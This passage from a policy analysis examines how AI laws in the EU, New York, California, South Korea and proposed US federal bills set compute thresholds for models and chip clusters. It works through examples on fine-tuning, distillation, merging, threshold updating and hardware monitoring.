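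The EU has the same gap at a tenth of the compute. Its guidelines count the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds on. A base model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and modified with another 2 × 10²⁴ therefore passes the 10²⁵ threshold, but the modifier added only 22% of the base model's compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third test.

A legislator could close both gaps by making the firm whose training takes a model over the threshold responsible for that model. A minimum share of the training compute, perhaps 5%, would protect a small firm that happened to fine-tune a model just below the threshold.

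New York does add up the work of firms that cooperate, because the bill's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert. This would cover two firms that planned their modifications together, but not the strangers in the EU example.

### Distillation clauses

Inherited compute is harder to assign in distillation, because the new model (the student) contains none of its teacher's weights.

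The original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The Act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

Cooley confirms that the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, removed the clause and adopted a definition of "frontier model" almost identical to California's. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a distilled model will count as a frontier model only if its own training compute is above 10²⁶ FLOP.

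The EU total also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate private data for the student. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It generates 4 trillion tokens, which the developer keeps private, and a student with 250 billion parameters trains on them once. Generating the data takes about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

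| Rule | Relevant figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁵, so in the strictest class unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| Original RAISE Act | $4.2 million for training the student, or $9.8 million with the teacher's writing | Depends on what the $5 million includes and on the student's abilities |
| Amended RAISE Act | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ with the teacher's writing | Below 10²⁶, so not a frontier model |
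| Counting the teacher's training as well | 2.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Above both thresholds |

The main argument for counting the teacher's training compute is that the student's abilities partly depend on it. But every student would then be assigned the teacher's full compute, even a tiny model that learned only to sort emails. The original RAISE Act avoided this by covering only students with capabilities similar to the teacher's and by setting a minimum cost. That combination was sensible, but it gave up the advantage of a test that can be applied before training, since nobody can compare the two models' capabilities until the student exists.

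The word "smaller" was a weaker part of the definition because it would have excluded a student model as large as its teacher. A legislator reviving the clause should drop that word and specify whether the cost includes generating the teacher's outputs. The EU does not need such a clause because the Commission can designate a distilled model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

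### Merged models and unknown ancestry

A developer can merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. Under the EU guidelines, the merged model's total includes the compute used to produce the weights that were combined. The guidelines don't specify how to count compute when the merged models share an ancestor.

Suppose three firms each use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune the same base model, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a fourth firm merges the three versions. If the base model counts once, the total is 4.6 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU threshold. If it counts once for each version, the total is 1.26 × 10²⁵ and the merged model is presumed to be among the most advanced. Counting the base model once is better, since its developer trained it only once, and a single sentence in the guidelines could settle this.

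The merged model inherits the compute of the three original models, but the fourth firm won't become a provider under the one-third test, because averaging weights adds almost no training compute. The test also assumes a single original model. A rule for merging could instead use the combined compute, so that a firm that merged models and released a result above the threshold would have the duties of a provider.

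Models can also work together without sharing weights. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes a system in which six openly available models read and built on one another's answers. It outperformed GPT-4o on an automated test of chat responses, although each model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Harned finds it unclear how compute thresholds would apply. The EU guidelines add up compute only when a developer combines weights, so they seem to leave such a system out. Leaving it out is reasonable for a rule about training, since the improvement comes from extra inference. Adding the six training totals would also put duties on anyone who connected several models in ordinary software.

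The practical difficulty with a long chain of fine-tuned and merged models is identifying the earlier models. A firm that modifies a model may have only its weights and its name. Legislators could require anyone who releases a modified model to list its immediate parents and the compute added, so that the next firm could work out the total without investigating the whole chain. Older models would still have gaps in their history. If the missing compute could determine whether a model is above a threshold, a regulator would learn more from testing the model than from estimating its compute again.

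## Setting the training threshold and keeping it current

Once a law defines which operations count and who is responsible for them, it needs a threshold. Most legislators have chosen either 10²⁵ FLOP, which the European Union uses for the most capable models, or 10²⁶ FLOP, which South Korea and several American states use.

### The thresholds so far

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | What crossing it triggers |
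|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | July 2025 | An indication that the model is general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties apply from August 2025 | A presumption of systemic risk, which brings notification, testing, security and incident reports |
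| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety plan from large developers |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Risk assessment and a risk-management system |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | Duties close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably 10²⁶ | Passed in 2026 | The same transparency duties, plus outside audits |

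Illinois's SB 315 probably uses the same training threshold as the California and New York transparency rules. This is an inference from Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, which describes SB 315 as those rules with audits added.

The same compute figure can have different legal effects. Developers can rebut the EU's threshold but not California's. South Korea treats compute as one of several conditions, along with how advanced the system is and how widely its risks could spread.

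CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the high American thresholds to the example of Executive Order 14110. When President Biden signed the order, the best-known frontier model was GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ therefore excluded existing models and would first apply to the next generation. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵, which was low enough to include GPT-4. Both sides had much the same evidence, but the Americans wanted warning of something new, while the Europeans wanted to impose duties on the best models already on sale.

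### Choosing a number

A legislator can choose a threshold by listing known models in order of training compute, having experts mark the ones that should be subject to the duty, and counting the models that each possible threshold would wrongly cover or miss. This is better than copying another jurisdiction's threshold.

Suppose the experts think 20 of the 150 models on the list deserve testing. Eight of the 20 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, seven used between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, four used between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵, and one, a small distilled model, used less than 10²⁵. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic because there are many more small models than large ones.

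| Threshold | Models covered | Covered wrongly | Missed | Harmless models added per risky model gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 2 | 12 | – |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 25 | 10 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 50 | 31 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 150 | 130 | 0 | 99 |

Debate over where to set the threshold should focus on the last column. Lowering it from 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ brings in four more risky models and 21 harmless ones, or about five harmless models for each risky one. If the law requires only a notification that costs a company $10,000, it wastes about $50,000 for each extra risky model it finds, which seems cheap. If it requires a $1 million audit, the waste is about $5 million. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ to catch the last risky model would waste about $1 million on notifications or $99 million on audits.

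The right threshold therefore depends on the duty, and a law with both light and heavy duties has good reason to use two thresholds. In comments on California's draft policy report, published by the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the authors argued on their own behalf that limiting innovation is a greater worry in some fields than in others. One example is a field where many small start-ups are trying to build AI into risky services such as healthcare.

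The experts' marks are the weak part of this method, because judging whether an untested model deserves testing is partly a guess. The ranking is also uncertain, since many of the compute figures are estimates by outsiders. Before choosing a threshold, a legislator should check whether doubling or halving every estimate, for example, would change the choice.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered over 30 publicly announced models by June 2025, according to Epoch AI. That count is a minimum for its date because it leaves out unannounced models and those with too little information to estimate their training compute. The number must have risen since.

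*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning, gives the most useful forecast. It projects how much compute will be used for training worldwide and divides it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. By the end of 2028, it expects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP, both with 90% confidence. It also expects the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. The forecast dates from April 2025, when developers were only beginning to move spending from pre-training to reasoning training, and a lasting shift towards smaller models would make it too high.

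Even the bottom of the lower range would affect how many staff a regulator needs. If reviewing one model takes two specialists a month, reviewing 45 models would take one specialist seven and a half years, and reviewing 306 would take 51 years. An agency that hired only enough staff for the dozen or so models it saw in its first year would have a backlog by its third.

### What delay does to a fixed number

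As training methods improve and budgets grow, a fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite directions.

The table starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, set when the largest training run used that much. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the lowest of the efficiency estimates, and that the largest run grows fourfold each year, near the pace Epoch AI has estimated for past frontier models. The follower is a firm that always uses 5% as much compute as the leader.

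| Years later | Compute needed for the original capability | Largest run | Follower's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

After two years, a developer can match the model that prompted the law with about a ninth of the compute set by the threshold. After three years, the follower is above the threshold, although its position relative to the leader hasn't changed. After two years, the legislator would have to divide the threshold by nine to keep up with the capability, but multiply it by 16 to keep it at the level of the largest run. The two results differ by a factor of 144, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

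Whether covering the follower is a mistake depends on the law's purpose. By year three, its model uses more compute and better methods than the frontier model that first worried legislators, so it is presumably more capable. A law against dangerous abilities as such should cover it. Covering it is a mistake only if the law is meant for whatever is new, or if society has since learned to cope with the older abilities.

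### Ways to keep it current

If the number is fixed, a developer planning next year's training run knows what the law will be, but any change has to go through the legislature. A lot can change even before a law takes effect. In amending New York's Act, for example, legislators rewrote its definition of a frontier model nine months before the start date.

Scheduled reviews make it harder to overlook an outdated threshold, but they are too slow on their own to keep it current. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. If reviews are a year apart and a bill takes another year to pass, an outdated threshold can stay in force for two years. In that time, efficiency would improve ninefold at the lowest estimate and 36-fold at Ho and colleagues' rate of six times a year.

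Giving an agency the power to amend the number shortens the delay. The AI Act goes further and instructs the European Commission to amend its thresholds when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware require it. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. South Korea leaves the figure to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a new Act. But the power to amend may go unused. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023 and was still in place when Bertuzzi described it as outdated in 2026.

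The usual objection is that an agency could move the threshold to reach companies the legislature meant to leave alone. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compromise in a 2025 bill. The bill defines advanced systems by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, and requires Congress to approve it by joint resolution. That protects companies from a hostile agency but brings back most of the delay of legislating. Legislators could instead let the agency change the threshold on its own within limits, for example by no more than a factor of three in a year and only after publishing its evidence.

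A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far updates automatically. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough that a small agency could plan for it.

However, a relative threshold corrects only for growing budgets. It rises with the largest run, so it moves further away from developers who match old capabilities with less compute. It can also suddenly stop covering a model. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. If that run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁶ and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ is covered. If a competitor then finishes a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶ and the first model is no longer covered, although it is no safer than before. Its developer can't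 easily predict this, because the size of the competitor's run is a trade secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a new threshold every six months, with a rule that models already covered stay covered until they are reviewed.

A rebuttable presumption keeps the threshold the same but lets providers contest how their own models are classified. It suits a threshold that covers too many models, since the provider of a harmless model has the evidence and a motive to present it. But each case takes an official's time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, so even if providers challenged only a third of the classifications, there would be 55 cases. A presumption also can't bring in models that the threshold misses, so a law still needs a power to designate them, like the EU's.

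The best arrangement is probably two thresholds that move separately. The lower one would trigger notification and a short round of tests, and an agency would lower it as training efficiency improved. The higher one would trigger audits and other expensive duties, and would rise with the size of the largest training run. Legislators would then not have to correct opposite errors with a single number, though neither threshold would catch a model trained with far less compute.

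### The dispute over 10²⁵ in Washington

This problem became a political argument in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story, the bill would require testing and outside evaluation of frontier models and let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

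David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March, objected the next day, asking on X whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. In the same post, he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November, he said that the proposed threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

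10²⁷ FLOP is plausible for the largest training runs of 2026, though developers haven't confirmed it. If it is right, a threshold of 10²⁵ is low for a law meant to cover only the newest models. GPT-5 suggested setting the threshold at least a factor of ten below the largest run, which would put it at 10²⁶ or somewhat lower.

But a 100-fold gap also determines how long the law will cover models with today's leading capabilities. The table shows how long it would take before those capabilities could be reached with less compute than each threshold, assuming they need 10²⁷ FLOP now.

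| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold of 10²⁶ | Threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

Congress rarely revises a technical statute within two years, so a threshold of 10²⁶ could stop covering new models at today's frontier level before anyone amended it. A threshold of 10²⁵ would keep covering them for about twice as long. A statute that sets the higher threshold should therefore also include a quick way to change it.

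Sacks's argument about small developers depends on a different clause. The scope rule in the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, covers only developers that meet two conditions. They must develop models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and they must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states the same rule.

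With that second condition, the compute threshold hardly affects who is covered. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, so a company with a research budget of $1 billion could pay for over 140 such runs. Nearly any firm of that size that trains its own large language models will pass 10²⁵. A small firm that passes it won't meet the budget condition. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would mainly exempt big companies with efficient methods, which are not the companies Sacks says he is worried about.

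It is less clear whether the draft bill keeps the revenue or spending condition. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the condition to the framework and doesn't say whether the bill includes it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that it does. Neither of the two reports of Sacks's objection mentions such a condition. His complaint would be much stronger if the draft dropped the condition, or if it applied basic duties to everyone above 10²⁵, as California does above 10²⁶.

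As the AI market grows, more companies will earn $500 million from it, and adjusting that figure for inflation won't offset the growth. The framework would therefore have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. According to the framework, a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the compute objection directly. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied at length to critics of the leaked draft, and thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him. The four main criticisms he listed were the bill's override of state laws, the difficulty of blocking a model, its risk thresholds, and its failure to reflect the summer's incidents. The "risk thresholds" are the amounts of harm that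 count as catastrophic, such as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, not amounts of FLOP.

The closest thing to a reply came in August, before the leak, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. He also said that many of the regulations it had supported exempted firms below a certain size (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). Start-ups dispute that such exemptions protect them, as Lawfare notes in discussing the $500 million revenue conditions in California and New York.

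The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, shares Sacks's dislike of compute thresholds. Its paper *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that small teams can build expensive models, so neither compute nor training cost separates small developers from large ones, and recommends using revenue instead. Anthropic partly accepts this in its framework, but the framework's alternative condition on research spending would still cover a start-up with no revenue and a research budget above $1 billion. The remaining disagreement is therefore about very well-funded start-ups. The spending condition seems justified, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford a safety team, and its models are as likely to be dangerous as those of a rival with customers.

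### The rival bills

The main alternative in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Its compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out three levels of duty:

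- Any developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- A "very large" developer, at $5 billion and $10 billion, must also keep a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment. The post puts about five companies at this level.

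The post's author had criticised an earlier draft for relying on revenue alone, which would have let a rich laboratory with no sales train frontier models without any duties. The lowest level of the new bill covers such laboratories.

Despite its higher compute threshold, FRONTIER would place more duties on some start-ups than Anthropic's framework would. The well-funded start-up from the earlier comparison of triggers trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $50 million and spends $600 million a year on AI research. Anthropic's framework wouldn't cover it, because it meets neither money condition, but FRONTIER would give it basic duties at once. After two years at that rate, its total spending would pass $1 billion, and with any growth in revenue it would count as a large developer and need an annual audit. The efficient laboratory has a 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, $2 billion in revenue and a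 $1.5 billion research budget. That budget would bring it under Anthropic's framework even if less than $500 million of its revenue came from AI, but FRONTIER wouldn't cover it.

The bills also differ in how easily anyone could correct these results. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who calls the rulemaking power very strong in FRONTIER and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that under the draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is in some tension with Anthropic's position when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. It called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting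 point that might miss some powerful models, and said that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advanced.

Bullock does see a case for the weaker power. Someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the agency's power if they feared that a president would use it against an AI company he disliked. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi relays an early complaint that the regulator could move FRONTIER's thresholds and so cover openly released models. Congress could address both worries by writing a minimum and a maximum into the statute, which would limit how far an official could move the threshold. That seems better than denying the agency any power to change the number, because a figure like 10²⁶ goes out of date quickly.

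Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a third bill. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block models it considers unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Press accounts of the negotiations give no compute figure.

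None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on FRONTIER in November and a possible floor vote in December. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft in early November. The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of their AI legislation is still unclear. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again and could choose new thresholds.

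## Capacity thresholds for clusters and chips

A capacity threshold depends only on equipment, so a regulator can check whether a cluster exceeds it by counting chips, even if nobody has trained a large model on them. To apply a training threshold, the regulator needs the developer's plans or records.

### What makes a group of chips a cluster

Before anyone counts chips, the law has to define which ones belong together. Five criteria are available.

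Computing speed, measured in FLOP per second, limits how soon a cluster can finish a training run, so most rules use it to set the minimum size of a covered cluster. Network bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between machines each second. Because slow links leave chips idle during training, a bandwidth condition excludes a building full of machines that couldn't work together on one model.

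Accelerator memory is the fast memory attached to AI chips, which holds the model's parameters while the chips compute. A memory limit can cover fairly slow chips that could still hold a large model. A location requirement limits a rule to machines close enough to work together efficiently, and gives inspectors a specific site to visit. Ownership determines who files the report, and a law could also use it to add up all the hardware one company holds.

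Any threshold that applies site by site becomes weaker when operators spread hardware across several sites.

### The US order and the proposed reporting rule

Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered clusters that met three conditions: the machines were in a single data centre, they were connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and the cluster had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

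Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A developer who only rented the machines probably did not have to report the cluster, but would still have had to report a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

These conditions applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own. Its proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the speed threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, raised the bandwidth threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The higher bandwidth threshold excluded machines linked at 200 Gbit/s, which the order had covered. Dropping the location requirement could have made the rule broader, because two linked sites might count as one cluster. However, the proposed regulation still required "data center networking", while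 the department's summary mentioned only "networking", so it is unclear whether a long-distance link between two sites would have counted.

Commerce also clarified that operators measuring speed had to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and leave out sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and can double its advertised peak. But the proposal didn't specify a number format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 51,000 H100s with 8-bit numbers and 101,000 with 16-bit ones. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster format, and hence the lower number of chips, but a final rule should have made this explicit.

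Companies would have reported every quarter and included any cluster they planned to acquire in the next six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its model and cluster thresholds, and that answering its questions would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

The rule was still a proposal in the November 2024 copy that AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarises. President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. The White House's June 2026 order on frontier models has no cluster threshold.

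### International proposals

The lowest cluster threshold comes from a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of AI far more capable than people. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For existing models, it would prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP.

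To enforce these limits, governments would place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspectors. The term includes any group of AI chips with more computing speed, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they are networked to work together. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the US order required all of its conditions to be met. Three servers with eight H100s each would therefore count if they were in the same building.

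| Criterion | US order of 2023 | Commerce proposal of 2024 | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, operations per second | 10²⁰ | Over 10²⁰, without sparsity | Over 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Memory | None | None | Over 1,280 gigabytes, as an alternative to speed |
| Bandwidth | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s, as one way to qualify |
| Location | Single data centre | Not required | Same place, as one way to qualify |
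| Who reports | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | The same, if a US person | National governments |

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, partly because few individuals own that many. Likewise, 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce, because small groups of chips are harder to find. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are, but some owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into a monitored facility and use them remotely.

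The treaty also restricts AI research, which is its most controversial part. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so does the size of the clusters that inspectors must monitor. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall below two after two years and below one after three. The coalition would then have to monitor single chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues don't think that would be desirable even if it were possible, so they would slow the research instead. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

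*How to Catch a GPU* lists two other proposals that set much higher limits on speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would license clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and prohibit them above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would license them above 10¹⁸ and prohibit them above 10²⁰. Both would also license training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁷.

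### From speed to training compute

The hardware method of counting compute can also be used to calculate how much compute a cluster could supply in a given time, by multiplying its combined peak speed by utilisation and running time. A cluster at the US order's threshold, running at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would need 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%.

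Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

The same calculation can test whether a proposal's cluster threshold supports its training threshold. It does so if a cluster just below the cluster threshold would take impractically long to complete a training run that meets the training threshold. The table assumes 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

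| Proposal | Cluster threshold, FLOP per second | Approximate number of H100s | Training threshold, FLOP | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, reporting | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 29 days |
| Aguirre, licence | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 289 days |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 10²⁷ | 289 days |
| Miotti, licence | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10²⁵ | 7.9 years |
| Miotti, prohibition | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 10²⁷ | 7.9 years |
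| Scher, monitoring | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 10²² | 18 days |
| Scher, ban on further training of existing models | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 10²³ | 6 months |
| Scher, ban on training | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |

Frontier training runs usually take months, so a year is a reasonable dividing line. Miotti's thresholds are well beyond it, since they imply a run of eight years. Developers would have little reason to attempt this, because better chips and methods would make the work obsolete long before it finished.

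Aguirre's thresholds are slightly too loose, because a patient developer could finish a training run on a cluster just below them in under ten months. This matters more for the licence than for the prohibition. A regulator would already know about a cluster just below 10²⁰ FLOP/s, because it would need a licence, but a cluster just below 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would not need one.

The US thresholds for clusters and models don't match. A company with 50,000 H100s was below the cluster threshold in either number format, yet it could have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model in about two months. The order still required the developer to report that model, but the cluster reports would have missed some clusters capable of such a run, so they were a weak check on developers who failed to report.

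For the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the threshold for the general ban in two years. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. They accept that the monitoring threshold can be reached this quickly because they think training on that scale probably poses little risk.

They don't discuss the ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP when they explain the cluster threshold. Under the same assumptions, 16 H100s reach that figure in 73 days. The cluster threshold therefore offers little protection against prohibited work on existing models, and the treaty would have to rely on other kinds of monitoring to detect that work. For this ban to take as long to break as the general one, the threshold would have to be ten times lower, at fewer than two H100s.

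The treaty defines an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers but counts every operation in an 8-bit training run, so the times in the table would be half as long for 8-bit training. Other proposals that combine the two measures this way would have the same problem. A drafter should use the fastest format suitable for training in both measures.

A legislator can also work backwards from a training threshold by dividing it by the utilisation and the longest plausible running time:

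10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

To cover every cluster that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, the threshold would have to be about 8,000 H100s, less than a twelfth of the US figure. At the price Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about $250 million. For the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be about 800 H100s, costing $25 million.

Lowering the threshold this far affects many more operators. An H100 in a data centre needs roughly a kilowatt, so 10,000 need about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many contain ordinary servers and would not be covered, but a regulator might have to ask operators what their data centres contain.

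The same paper finds that outsiders can detect most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but detection becomes much less reliable below that size. Miotti's prohibition threshold is close to that size. The licence thresholds and the 16-chip limit are far below it, so they depend heavily on honest declarations, sales records and whistleblowers.

### What capacity cannot show

A cluster's speed does not show whether its machines are training a model, serving customers or simulating the weather. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order of July 2025, covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, whether for inference, training or simulation. That is about the power needed for 100,000 H100s, so the threshold is similar in size to the 2023 order's. Grouping these uses makes sense in an order meant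 to speed up construction, but in a law about dangerous models it would put a weather centre and an AI developer in the same class.

The harm from covering clusters that don't train AI models depends on what the rule requires. A weather centre could easily file a short report every quarter. But a ban on all clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP per second would also apply to the centre and to any company running finished models at that scale. Scher and colleagues avoid this by allowing large clusters in monitored facilities, where inspectors first establish whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. This allows harmless uses but requires much more intrusive inspection.

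*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that electricity records can't by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations. It also found no published study of how often they would misidentify other work as training.

Software that combines power use with network traffic and chip activity does better, and has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But if only 50 of 1,000 jobs are AI training, a classifier that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job would flag about 48 of those 50 and about 48 of the other 950, so half of its flags would be false alarms. Researchers also haven't systematically tested these classifiers against operators who try to mislead them. The classifiers are therefore better suited to choosing which clusters to ask about than to proving a violation.

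Meters inside chips might eventually provide better evidence. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its designers built them to find faults, not to enforce laws. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Without such evidence, a law can require operators to state what their machines are for, as export controls can require buyers to state the intended use of goods. Alternatively, it can cover a cluster because the cluster is linked to a particular model.

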